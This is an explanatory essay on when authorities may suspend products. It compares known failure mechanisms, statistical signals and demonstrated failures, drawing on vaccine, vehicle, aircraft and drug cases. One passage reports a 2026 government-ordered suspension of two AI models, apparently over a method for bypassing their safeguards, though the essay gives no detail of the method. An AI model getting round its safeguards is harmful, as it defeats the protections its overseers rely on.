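# Suspending a Product: Known Failure Mechanism Versus Statistical Signal as Grounds

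## Suspension and the two kinds of evidence for it

A suspension temporarily takes a product out of use while someone investigates or fixes a danger. Aviation authorities suspend aircraft types, health ministries suspend vaccines, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models for every customer. Such decisions rest mainly on two kinds of evidence. Investigators may know how the product fails, or they may know only that its users are harmed more often than they should be, but not why. The decision is usually fairly easy when an authority has both kinds of evidence, and hard when it has only one.

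### Recall, withdrawal and warning

Recalls, withdrawals and safety warnings are easy to confuse with suspensions. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers consumer products in general, defines a recall as any measure that aims to get a product back from consumers who already have it, and a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under the same Regulation, a safety warning gives consumers information they need for safe use and leaves the product in their hands. None of these definitions requires the measure to be temporary. An authority that suspends a product expects to decide again and may then reinstate it, lifting the order and allowing its use to resume, whereas permanent withdrawal rules out reinstatement.

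Medicines regulators make similar distinctions. The European Medicines Agency's *Notifying a change of marketing status* treats a company's temporary halt in sales, a suspension and a withdrawal as separate events, and requires a company that halts sales temporarily to give the date on which it expects to resume. In practice, "suspension" can still mean something close to permanent removal. The agency's *Hydroxyprogesterone caproate-containing medicinal products* concerns a synthetic hormone that doctors gave in pregnancy. The agency's safety committee recommended suspension, citing a possible cancer risk in people exposed to the drug in the womb and data on how well it worked, but the advice to patients was simply that these medicines should leave the market.

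### Two faulty heaters

Suppose a technician opens an electric heater that has scorched a carpet and sees that the contacts inside its thermostat have welded shut. The thermostat can no longer cut the current, so the heater runs until someone unplugs it and may set fire to something nearby. The technician repeats the result on a workbench, traces the welding to an alloy that melts under the heater's starting current, and learns from the parts list that only heaters made between March and June contain it. The technician has found a failure mechanism, the chain of causes by which a product does harm, known well enough to predict when the harm will happen and what would stop it. Engineers have used the term more loosely. The entry *failure mechanism* (2015) in Electropedia, an international engineering vocabulary, defines it as any "process that leads to failure", whether physical, chemical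 or logical, though the editors now mark the entry as obsolete.

Suppose the owners of a different heater report ten fires in a year, while owners of the same number of comparable heaters report five. Nobody has found anything wrong with the heater. The higher number of fires is a statistical signal, meaning a frequency or pattern of harm among users that seems too high to be chance, whatever its cause.

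Drug regulators use "signal" in a wider sense. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a signal as information from any source, including experiments, that suggests a new and possibly causal link and is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The threshold is deliberately low because a signal in this sense is a reason to start checking. The agency's safety committee may respond with routine monitoring alone, a request for more data, a change to the product information or a formal review. When it asks a company for data, the company usually has two months to reply and the committee takes 60 days to assess the answer.

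The technician knows how the first heater starts a fire, which units can start one and what change would prevent it, but not how many fires to expect. Estimating that requires further guesses. If one thermostat in a hundred welds shut in a year, one safety fuse in a hundred then fails to cut the power, and one overheating heater in ten stands near something that burns, the yearly chance of a fire is one in 100,000 per heater. If the guess about the fuse is wrong by a factor of ten, so is this estimate. Whoever counted the second heater's fires has a direct estimate of about five extra fires a year, but doesn't know which units are at fault or whether a new thermostat would help. An authority can therefore suspend the affected units of the first heater by production date and leave the rest on sale, whereas it has little choice but to suspend all units of the second heater or none.

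A third kind of evidence, the demonstrated failure, matters a great deal for software. This is a failure that someone can produce on demand, whether or not anyone can explain it or say how often it occurs in use. A tester might find that flicking a heater's dial back and forth four times always leaves the heater stuck on, without knowing why and without any reports of fires. The tester would still have to check whether other heaters do the same, but copies of a program run the same code, so a failure on one copy can usually be reproduced on all of them. The harm then depends heavily on who looks for the failure, because an arsonist who has heard of the heater trick can use it at the first attempt, while ordinary owners may never flick the dial four times.

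### Background rates, confounding and alarms

Ten fires look alarming because comparable heaters had only five. Those five are the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs among comparable people or products without the suspected cause. Even a rare harm occurs regularly in a large population. In *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated how many illnesses would follow a mass vaccination by coincidence alone. They multiplied the number of people by the ordinary rate of each illness and by the length of time after the injection. Among ten million people, they expected 7.71 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse, within six weeks. Using the high rate of sudden death recorded among migrant workers in Guangdong province, they expected about three sudden deaths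 among a million such workers within a day and 127 within six weeks. A health ministry that heard of those deaths without knowing the background rate could easily blame the vaccine.

Confounding occurs when a third factor produces a link between a product and a harm. If the second heater is the cheapest in the shop, its buyers may live in older houses with worse wiring, and the wiring may be starting the fires. With medicines, the third factor may be the patient's illness or another drug, so the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* cautions that a signal does not directly mean the medicine caused the harm.

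A false alarm is suspicion of a harmless product, and chance alone produces many of them. If five fires a year is normal for a heater model, ten or more will occur by chance in about three years out of a hundred. An authority watching a thousand such harmless models would therefore see about thirty of them reach at least double their normal number of fires each year. It could require a larger excess before acting, but it would then have more missed alarms, which are dangerous products that escape suspicion.

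*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* measured this trade-off for vaccines. The study compared rates of illness after vaccination with background rates, and included control outcomes that the vaccines do not cause. The method missed at most 20% of real problems, but it wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the control outcomes. A statistical correction reduced false alarms to the intended level but caused the method to miss more real problems.

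### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

People can die while a manufacturer waits to understand a failure mechanism before suspending a product. General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car with a faulty ignition switch. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (Valukas, 2014) describes to a US Senate subcommittee the investigation that GM commissioned into the delay. The key turned too easily to the "accessory" position, which stalled the moving car and cut its power steering and power brakes. GM's engineers knew this from the start of production but did not treat it as a safety problem, because they did not understand that the same turn of the key also disabled the airbags. In 2007, GM staff began to notice Cobalts whose airbags had not deployed in crashes. That same year, people outside the company connected the airbag failures to the position of the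 key.

GM's investigation dragged on while deaths and injuries mounted. One obstacle was that an engineer had strengthened the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, so investigators could not see why the accident data differed so much before and after the 2008 model year. In 2013 an outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and found the change. GM took another ten months to order the recall. Valukas blamed a lack of urgency and accountability, not any rule that the company must prove a cause first, so the case is not a clean test of such a rule. It does show how long a cause can stay hidden even when the company already knows half of the mechanism and can see a pattern of harm.

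The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety, also missed the warning signs. It told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had examined complaints, crash investigations and other data several times without finding a defect trend that would justify a formal investigation. A trend was hard to detect partly because of the background rate of non-deployments. Makers design airbags to stay folded in some crashes, so many of the non-deployments in any set of crash records do not indicate a defect.

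Acting on a signal can also lead to deaths. In 1974 and 1975, doctors reported two deaths after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, according to Nakayama's *Vaccine chronicle in Japan* (2013). Japan temporarily stopped using the vaccine, then brought it back only for children aged two and over, although whooping cough is most dangerous to infants. Few children received it. Cases of whooping cough rose from 206 in 1971 to more than 13,000 in 1979, with hundreds of childhood deaths, according to Decker and Edwards's *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* (2021). In the early 1990s, a US Institute of Medicine review accepted that the vaccine caused fever-related seizures and found the evidence consistent with a role in acute brain disease, but found no causal link with sudden infant death. Despite the vaccine's risks, the disease was far worse. The halt also led Japanese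 researchers to develop a gentler vaccine, which Japan has used since 1981. Vaccines of that type have since replaced the old one in most wealthy countries.

How fast the authority checks its suspicion matters a great deal. In March 2011 seven Japanese infants died within a week of routine vaccinations. Nakayama writes that Japan halted two newly introduced vaccines, then restarted them a month later because the risk of serious reactions was no higher than in other developed countries. According to Wang and colleagues, Israel interrupted its influenza vaccination campaign in 2006 after four people died within 24 hours of the injection, and resumed it once investigators established that age and existing illness put all four at high risk of sudden death.

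Japan was much slower with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. After reports of pain and other symptoms in 2013, the health ministry suspended its active recommendation of the vaccine, but not the vaccine itself. This was enough to reduce coverage from 70–80% of girls to below 1% within a year (*Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*). Investigators found no causal link, and a study of young women in the city of Nagoya found no association between the vaccine and the symptoms (*No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms*). The ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022.

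### Mixed evidence and the problem of AI models

Few cases rest on only one kind of evidence. Japan stopped using its combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 1993 because too many recipients developed aseptic meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. The authorities had a count of cases and part of a mechanism, since investigators knew that the mumps component was responsible but, according to Nakayama, nobody clearly identified why the combined vaccine caused more meningitis than a mumps vaccine on its own. Regulators also had some of both kinds of evidence when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2019 after two crashes. The US officials who suspended RotaShield, an infant vaccine, in 1999 had reports of bowel obstruction but no known mechanism.

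The AI suspension of June 2026 seems to have rested on neither a known failure mechanism nor a statistical signal. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. If that is right, the suspension was based on a demonstrated failure, without a count of actual harm or an explanation of why the safeguards failed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the models returned the next day, an outcome that Bove (2026) called a "fragile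 truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Engineers can often reproduce and count an AI model's failures, but they can seldom trace one to its cause as the technician did with the welded thermostat. An authority that required a known mechanism might hardly ever suspend an AI model, however much harm it was doing. If any demonstrated failure were enough, few models might stay in use for long. Authorities have to decide what evidence between those extremes should be enough to suspend a model, and what should be enough to bring it back.

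## What the law requires a regulator to prove

US courts have had to decide, mostly in disputes between the government and GM, whether a regulator must show why a product fails before it can act, or only that it does fail. These cases concerned recalls and warnings to owners, not suspensions, because US vehicle law requires manufacturers to notify owners of a safety defect and repair it, and normally lets owners keep driving in the meantime.

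The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gives little guidance on what a regulator must prove. It defines a defect as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", which is circular. The regulator has to prove both that a defect exists and that it poses an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury.

### Wheels that broke

In late 1959 GM began offering a new three-piece wheel on some pickup trucks, and by 1965 about 200,000 trucks had it. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that one of these wheels had failed and caused an accident that injured people. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated. Its engineers believed the wheels were badly made, while GM's engineers blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies. In 1970 the agency ordered GM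 to warn owners, and GM refused.

The government based its case on a count of failures, submitting sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels between them. A statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have produced 707 statements covering 1,503 failures. Even the higher figure is only about one in 540 of the 810,000 wheels GM had fitted. The trial judge held that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause, and granted the government summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial.

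In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, now known as *Wheels*, Judge Leventhal (1975) accepted half of this reasoning for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. He wrote that a finding of defect "may be based exclusively on the performance record of the vehicle or ...", meaning the count of its failures in real use. The regulator has to show a "significant" number of failures but does not have to identify any mistake in engineering, metallurgy or manufacture. A significant number is more than trivial and need not be a large share of the parts made. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

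But the court still considered the cause of a failure relevant. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks loaded within the limits in the owner's manual. Leventhal thought this far too narrow, since Congress had wanted to protect careless owners too and GM had told the agency that everybody knows trucks are sometimes overloaded. A wheel that breaks under foreseeable overloading is therefore defective, but a tyre that wears out with age or a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load is not.

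Leventhal then divided the burden of proof. If a part is supposed to last as long as the vehicle, the government makes its case by showing a significant number of failures. The court presumes that they happened in normal use, or under abuse the manufacturer should have foreseen, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Without that presumption, the government might have had to prove that no owner of a broken wheel had ever grossly overloaded the truck, which would be nearly impossible years later.

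GM nevertheless got the summary judgment reversed, because the statements the government had collected from owners contained material for a defence of gross abuse. One owner reported a truck and load weighing 9,700 pounds, when the proper maximum for trucks with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres. Most of the other statements contained little about loads, because the government had thought the question irrelevant and had not asked it. GM's defence was not especially strong. A plate on every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 pounds, which more than 40 of the 160 owners had accepted as correct, and a 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a boat. But GM was entitled to argue the defence at trial. A regulator that relies on a count of failures need not prove their cause, but it would be wise to record the circumstances of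 each one.

### When the manufacturer admits the defect

In two cases in 1977, GM admitted the defect and argued that the remaining danger was too small to justify a warning. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a part in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs that leaves the driver unable to steer when it breaks. The statistical signal was that GM had sold six times as many replacements for these cars as for the model years just before and after. Tests also showed that the metal could break from fatigue after many tight, slow turns. GM argued that losing steering while parking was not very dangerous, and its expert predicted only two more injuries over the remaining life of about 40,000 cars. The court found the risk unreasonable. Judge Leventhal dissented in part because he thought GM should be allowed to show that the failures happened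 only where they did little harm.

In the other case, *Carburetors*, workers had inserted some fuel plugs badly during assembly. A plug that came loose could spill petrol into the engine compartment, and GM acknowledged at least 665 reported fires. Its experts predicted no more than three further injuries, because many of the cars had been scrapped and most of the plugs that would come loose already had. Judge Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, replied that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large when the defect was admitted and more fires were certain. Wright also had reason to be wary of such forecasts, because GM had made a badly wrong one before. About seven years earlier, the agency had decided against requiring a warning, largely because GM predicted that failures would fall sharply.

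Knowing the cause changes what the regulator has to count. In *Wheels*, the number of past failures proved the defect. In *Carburetors*, nobody disputed that the plugs were faulty, and the court needed to know only that some fires would still occur.

### Cars that skidded

The government lost its largest case, a 1983 suit to make GM recall every X-car of the 1980 model year. X-cars were a line of front-wheel-drive cars that GM began selling in 1979. Many drivers complained that the rear wheels locked under moderate braking and sent the car into a spin.

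In the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *X-Cars*, Starr (1988) describes the evidence. NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it was ready to classify as probable cases of premature rear-wheel lock-up. Twelve drivers who had each experienced the problem more than once testified in court, and another 41 gave sworn testimony out of court. An NHTSA expert examined 109 written declarations and judged three-quarters of them consistent with rear-wheel lock-up. From this, a statistician inferred that about 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 complaints received by then were also consistent with it.

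GM and NHTSA together tested 302 X-cars, including 71 whose owners had complained, and 528 comparable cars. No test found a physical cause or reproduced the kind of incident the drivers had described. The rear wheels of the X-cars were no more likely to lock than those of other cars. The government therefore had no failure mechanism or demonstrated failure, and its case rested mainly on the complaints.

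In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, the government argued that under *Wheels* a count of failures was enough to prove a defect. The court disagreed because a skid is much weaker evidence of a defect than a broken wheel. Sound wheels almost never break during the ordinary life of a vehicle, so a broken one is itself a sign of a defect, but skids are common even in cars with sound brakes. The trial judge, Jackson (1987), explained that a wheel locks whenever the braking force exceeds the grip between tyre and road, even if every part of the brakes is working as intended. Worn tyres, a sloping road or a sudden turn of the steering wheel can all contribute, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

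The government had to prove that the X-cars skidded when a sound car would not have. The drivers were convinced that they had, but they could not measure the road's grip or the condition of their tyres when they braked. Judge Starr denied that the court was demanding an engineering explanation, but where the evidence of a defect is circumstantial, a judge may count the lack of one against the regulator. In practice, when the harm has many ordinary causes, a regulator may need to show a mechanism, or at least a failure it can reproduce.

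NHTSA had faced the same difficulty in an earlier investigation, which involved more than 23,000 reports of Ford cars slipping from park into reverse. That was almost six times the number of complaints it claimed for the X-cars. According to Starr, NHTSA settled the Ford investigation without a recall, partly because it could not easily tell how much the driver or the car had contributed to the incidents.

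### Complaints after a television film

The government also had an argument that did not depend on the drivers' judgement. If bad roads and bad driving caused the skids, drivers of other cars should have complained at a similar rate, but NHTSA said it had never received so many reports of this kind about any car.

GM replied that NHTSA had prompted many of the complaints. In January 1983 the agency gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. GM and NHTSA received more reports of skidding X-cars in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Of the sampled complaints that NHTSA had classified as consistent with rear-wheel lock-up, 91% mentioned the bad publicity. The film was also misleading. NHTSA had staged the skid on a slippery surface and told the driver not to ease off the brakes or steer out of it,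 but had not told the networks this.

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by a rise in failures. Suppose 1,000 drivers of a car skid every month and ten of them write to the regulator. If a news item persuades 100 of them to write, complaints rise tenfold although nobody skids more often. The drivers who write may be truthful, as the court accepted the X-car drivers were. But the number of complaints no longer measures how often the car skids, and comparing it with the number for cars that were never on the news is worthless.

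One remedy is to use only the reports from before the publicity. Before the film, GM and NHTSA had received 124 complaints of skidding in the 611,651 X-cars that GM had not recalled or had already altered. That complaint rate was slightly lower than the rate for some older Dodge and Plymouth cars that NHTSA had investigated for the same problem and cleared.

This comparison leaves out much of what might have helped the government. GM had fitted several combinations of brake parts, and its records showed that the most aggressive combinations drew most of the complaints. It had recalled many of those cars in 1981 and 1983, without admitting a defect, so the cars in the comparison were the ones with the fewest problems. The government chose to argue that the whole 1980 line was defective, but a narrower claim about the early brakes might have been more likely to succeed. Jackson remarked that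 the true reasons for the high rate of complaints before the publicity might never be known.

GM also produced figures showing that X-cars had fewer accidents than several competing models. The government answered that accidents due to a rare brake problem would not be noticeable in such figures, because driver error causes far more accidents. The appeals court called the government's arguments on this point substantial but did not rule on them.

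### Two airbag cases

An airbag inflator explosion is more like a wheel failure than a skid, because a sound inflator does not explode. In April 2026 NHTSA applied the *Wheels* decision to replacement inflators marked DTN60DB, which unknown importers had probably brought into the country illegally. NHTSA's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026) lists twelve crashes in which one of these inflators burst and threw metal at the driver, killing ten people and severely injuring two. The agency did not identify a root cause and said that the law did not require one. It also could not calculate a failure rate, because it had no reliable estimate of how many of these inflators were in use.

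NHTSA allowed 15 days for comments and finished the process the same month. The final decision, dated 29 April according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Bans Chinese DTN Air Bag Inflators in First Vehicle Equipment Ban* (2026), made it illegal to import or sell the inflators. The case was fairly easy because the apparent manufacturer had answered one request for information but missed the deadline for the next, and no carmaker stood to pay for a huge recall. The ban did little for people who already had one of the inflators. NHTSA's *What to Know* says an ordinary recall is unlikely because nobody has a list of the affected cars, and Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports another death in August.

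NHTSA has had much more trouble with inflators made by ARC Automotive and by Delphi under licence from ARC, although it did propose a mechanism for their failure. In the Federal Register's *Supplemental Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver and Passenger Air Bag Inflators* (2024), the agency traced the ruptures to the welding process. Welding can leave loose metal inside the inflator, which may block the only hole where gas can escape, so pressure builds until the inflator bursts. Some welds were also too weak. NHTSA knew of at least seven people injured and one killed in the United States, and it wanted to recall about 51 million inflators.

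ARC replied that the law does not treat occasional failures as a defect, since they are inevitable in mass production, and that NHTSA had not shown a common root cause. Tests of inflators from batches that manufacturers had already recalled had found no more faulty ones. TTNews' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall* reports that in December 2024 the agency backed away from the recall to investigate further, after the industry questioned whether all the inflators were defective. Even with a good explanation of why seven or so inflators burst, the agency would not know how many of the other 51 million have the same fault.

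Leventhal had anticipated this dispute in his partial dissent in *Pitman Arms*. He distinguished the few bad products that any factory turns out, a risk buyers accept, from a defect that is systematic in a class of cars. A regulator can show that a defect is systematic with either an unusually high failure rate or tests indicating that the part is likely to fail under normal conditions.

### A defect without any failures

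Both *Wheels* and *X-Cars* began with failures on the road. In an enforcement bulletin on automated driving and other safety technology, NHTSA (2016) described the opposite approach, which starts from a known cause of failure. The agency relies on the performance record when it does not know the cause. When it does, it says it does not need to analyse that record. For software and other electronic systems, a defect then exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

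Suppose an engineer reads a braking system's code and finds that the brakes will stop responding to the pedal whenever two sensors disagree for more than a second. Under the bulletin, NHTSA could find a defect before any car had failed to stop. It would still have to show an unreasonable risk, normally by arguing that the fault is likely to be involved in more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. But it considers some hazards, including fire and loss of control, unreasonable by their nature, and unresponsive brakes would surely qualify.

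NHTSA's claim that a known cause makes the performance record unnecessary seems sensible, but its legal footing is weaker than that of *Wheels*. The claim appears in a bulletin, which is guidance and does not have the force of law. The bulletin cites *Wheels*, but the court there said that failures can make up for an unknown cause and did not have to consider the reverse. It also cites *Carburetors*, where the cause was known but there had been hundreds of fires. The closest support is Leventhal's partial dissent, which says that if the Cadillac case had arisen when the cars were nearly new, proof that the part would fail in foreseeable driving would have been enough, "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". The bulletin quotes a nearby passage on systematic defects but doesn't mention that it comes from a dissent.

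The bulletin still appears to be in force. It was on NHTSA's *Guidance Documents* list in November 2025, and NHTSA's text was still on the Transportation Department's website in June 2026.

### Emergency powers over aircraft

The vehicle cases took years. Nader wrote his letter about the wheels in 1968, and in 1975 the appeals court was still sending the case back for a possible trial. The government sued over the X-cars in 1983 and lost its appeal in 1988. A manufacturer that disputes an order can hold off complying until the government proves the defect in court on the balance of probabilities, but it risks a fine if it loses. Emergency powers let the authority act first and defend its decision afterwards.

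Section 46105(c) of title 49 of the US Code lets the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue orders at once, with or without notice, when the Administrator "is of the opinion that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce" and that it requires immediate action. The Administrator must also immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The FAA cited this power when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

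The FAA could justify an order with either an unexplained run of crashes or a single dangerous failure that engineers had reproduced on the ground, because the statute does not mention a mechanism, a number of accidents or a probability. The Administrator's opinion needs some basis, because an airline or manufacturer can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. But the court must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so the FAA's task is much easier than proving its case afresh before a judge.

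The FAA usually acts through an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict aircraft of a given type. Its rules require it to find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. This comes closer to requiring a known mechanism, because it is hard to predict that a condition will develop in other aircraft without some idea of what the condition is. But the FAA does not have to explain how the condition arose.

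### Emergency powers over medicines

US drug law favors manufacturers less than vehicle law does, even when there is no emergency. After offering a hearing, the government can withdraw a drug's approval if evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence means that it is no longer shown to be safe. Serious doubt about safety can therefore be enough to withdraw approval, whereas in *X-Cars* the doubt helped GM.

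Hearings can take years, so Congress added a faster power in 1962. If the Secretary of Health finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately and must then offer the manufacturer an expedited hearing. Only the Secretary can make this decision, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates medicines. Under the FDA's regulations, a hazard can be imminent before anyone has suffered the expected injury. Whether a hazard qualifies depends on how many injuries officials expect and how severe and lasting they would be.

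Joseph Califano, then Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, first used the power in July 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Some patients who took it developed lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Doctors understood part of the mechanism. They knew that phenformin raised lactic acid levels and that patients with poor kidney function were at greater risk, but they could not reliably predict who would fall ill. Califano relied on reported cases and estimates of how often the condition occurred.

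Califano weighed five things: how severe the harm would be during the ordinary withdrawal process, how likely it was in that time, what would happen to patients who had to stop taking the drug, whether that process would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder measure would protect people. None of these depends on knowing how the drug causes harm, although a well-understood mechanism might have made a milder measure work, for example by showing doctors which patients to exclude. Even though the drug was called an imminent hazard, Califano delayed the suspension by about 90 days so that patients could move to other treatments. A group of doctors and patients sued, and in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal court declined to block the order. The FDA permanently withdrew approval in November 1978.

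Vaccines, blood products and other biological medicines come under a separate rule, section 601.6 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets the FDA suspend a licence when the agency has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revocation exists and creates a danger to health. One ground for revocation is that the product is not safe and effective for all its intended uses. Others concern the factory, such as failing to meet manufacturing standards or refusing to admit inspectors, so the FDA can sometimes suspend a product without evidence that it has harmed anyone. After suspending a licence, the agency must either start proceedings to revoke it or, if the manufacturer agrees, postpone them while the problem is resolved.

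In August 2025 the FDA suspended the US licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, after reports that some recipients had become seriously ill with symptoms like those of chikungunya. The rule would not have required the FDA to show a mechanism, though there was an obvious candidate because Ixchiq contains a live, weakened form of the virus.

Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the European Union's main law on medicines, requires national authorities to suspend, revoke or change a medicine's authorisation if they take the view that it is harmful, that it does not work, that its risks outweigh its benefits or that its composition is not as declared. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about slimming drugs under an earlier version of this law, the EU's Court of First Instance held that the authority has to make the case against the medicine but does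 not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. Solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about safety or efficacy is enough.

Article 107i covers urgent cases. An EU-wide review starts when safety monitoring leads a member state to consider suspending a medicine. If urgent action is necessary to protect public health, the state can suspend the medicine on its own territory without waiting for the result, but it must give its reasons to the other states, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day. The monitoring data that prompt such a review are often signals that no one has explained yet.

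| Power | What the authority must show | Is a mechanism required? | When others can test the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles: recall based on the performance record (*Wheels*, *X-Cars*) | A significant number of failures in normal use, and an unreasonable risk | No, but its absence can count against the regulator if the harm has many ordinary causes | Before the manufacturer complies, if it refuses and goes to court |
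| US vehicles: recall based on a known cause (NHTSA's 2016 bulletin) | A known cause of a hazard, and an unreasonable risk | Yes, and it takes the place of a count of failures | As above |
| US aircraft: emergency order, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | The Administrator's opinion that a safety emergency requires immediate action | No | After the order |
| US drugs: "imminent hazard" suspension | The Secretary's finding of an imminent hazard to public health | No | After the suspension, at an expedited hearing |
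| US biological medicines: licence suspension, 21 CFR 601.6 | Reasonable grounds to believe that a ground for revocation exists and endangers health | No | After the suspension, in revocation proceedings |
| EU medicines: Article 116 | Harm, lack of efficacy, risks that outweigh benefits, or a wrong composition | No; well-founded doubt can be enough | Usually during a scientific review, and later in court |
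| EU medicines: urgent national suspension, Article 107i | A need for urgent action to protect public health | No | After the suspension, in an EU-wide review |

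## Judging a statistical signal

US and European law often lets an authority suspend a product on a statistical signal alone, so it is important to check whether the signal is real. Statisticians who monitor medicines have a fairly settled method. They define the harm, count the people exposed to the product, and estimate how many of them would have suffered the harm anyway. They compare that estimate with the number of known cases, then look for anything that could have distorted either figure. FDA (2024) describes similar steps in a guide for its staff who monitor drugs and vaccines already on sale.

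RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, is a hard test of this method because the basic calculation made the vaccine look harmless. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and was putting about 50,000 US children in hospital each year. Regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By early July 1999, US authorities had reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds inside the next and can block it. All 15 recovered, but at least eight needed surgery.

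### Observed and expected cases

Investigators first decide what counts as a case. Vomiting and stomach pain have many causes, so a loose definition would include infants who never had intussusception. Doctors had confirmed all 15 reported cases with imaging. Diagnoses from a database are less reliable. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), a summary of an expert workshop, describes a later study in which medical charts confirmed only 60% of the 67 cases found by a database search. A narrow definition can also expose a signal that a broad one would hide, as when doctors in 2021 noticed blood clots combined with low platelet counts after some Covid-19 vaccines.

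The next two figures are the number of doses and the background rate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published both on 16 July 1999. In CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the manufacturer's estimate is that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June. Hospital records from New York for the years before the vaccine gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The number of cases to expect by coincidence comes from the same multiplication that Wang and colleagues used for mass vaccination in China:

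expected cases = doses given × background rate × length of the risk window

The risk window is the period after a dose in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the harm. With a window of one week, the calculation is:

1,500,000 × (51 ÷ 100,000 per year) × (7 ÷ 365 years) ≈ 15

Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Eleven of those 12 had received the vaccine before June, the period in which the 1.5 million doses were given. Doctors had therefore reported 11 cases in a period when chance alone would produce about 15. CDC acknowledged that the number was within the expected range.

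All the numbers in the formula are uncertain. Peter and Myers put the number of doses at about one million, which would reduce the expected cases to ten. The background rate can vary much more. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) gives a worldwide average of 74 cases per 100,000 infants a year, with a range from 9 to 328. At the lowest rate, investigators would expect fewer than three cases among the RotaShield infants in the week after a dose, so 11 would be alarming. At the highest rate, they would expect 94.

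Even the right rate for the right country can mislead if it is an average over the first year of life. Intussusception is most common between 4 and 10 months of age, according to the review *Childhood Intussusception*. Doctors gave the first dose of RotaShield at about two months, when the risk is lower, and 13 of the 15 infants fell ill after a first dose. The yearly average therefore overstated how many of those cases were likely to be coincidences.

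### Why CDC acted anyway

The comparison was also lopsided because the expected figure was an estimate of all the cases that would occur, while the observed figure included only reported cases. CDC's information came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which depends largely on doctors and parents choosing to send in reports.

*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later estimated how many cases VAERS had missed, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. If researchers find 100 cases in hospital records and 47 of them also appear in VAERS, then VAERS has probably picked up about 47% of all cases. Peter and Myers report that 47% was the estimate for RotaShield. Adjusting for the missed cases raises the count from 11 to about 23, roughly one and a half times the expected number.

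In early July, CDC probably knew of a much smaller share of the cases. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, and investigators had confirmed 98 of them. Doctors had mostly stopped using the vaccine in July, so many of those infants must already have been ill, or about to become ill, when CDC was counting 15. The eventual consensus was that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants. At that rate, if 1.5 million doses had reached between 500,000 and 1.5 million infants, the vaccine had caused roughly 50 to 150 cases, and CDC knew of only a handful.

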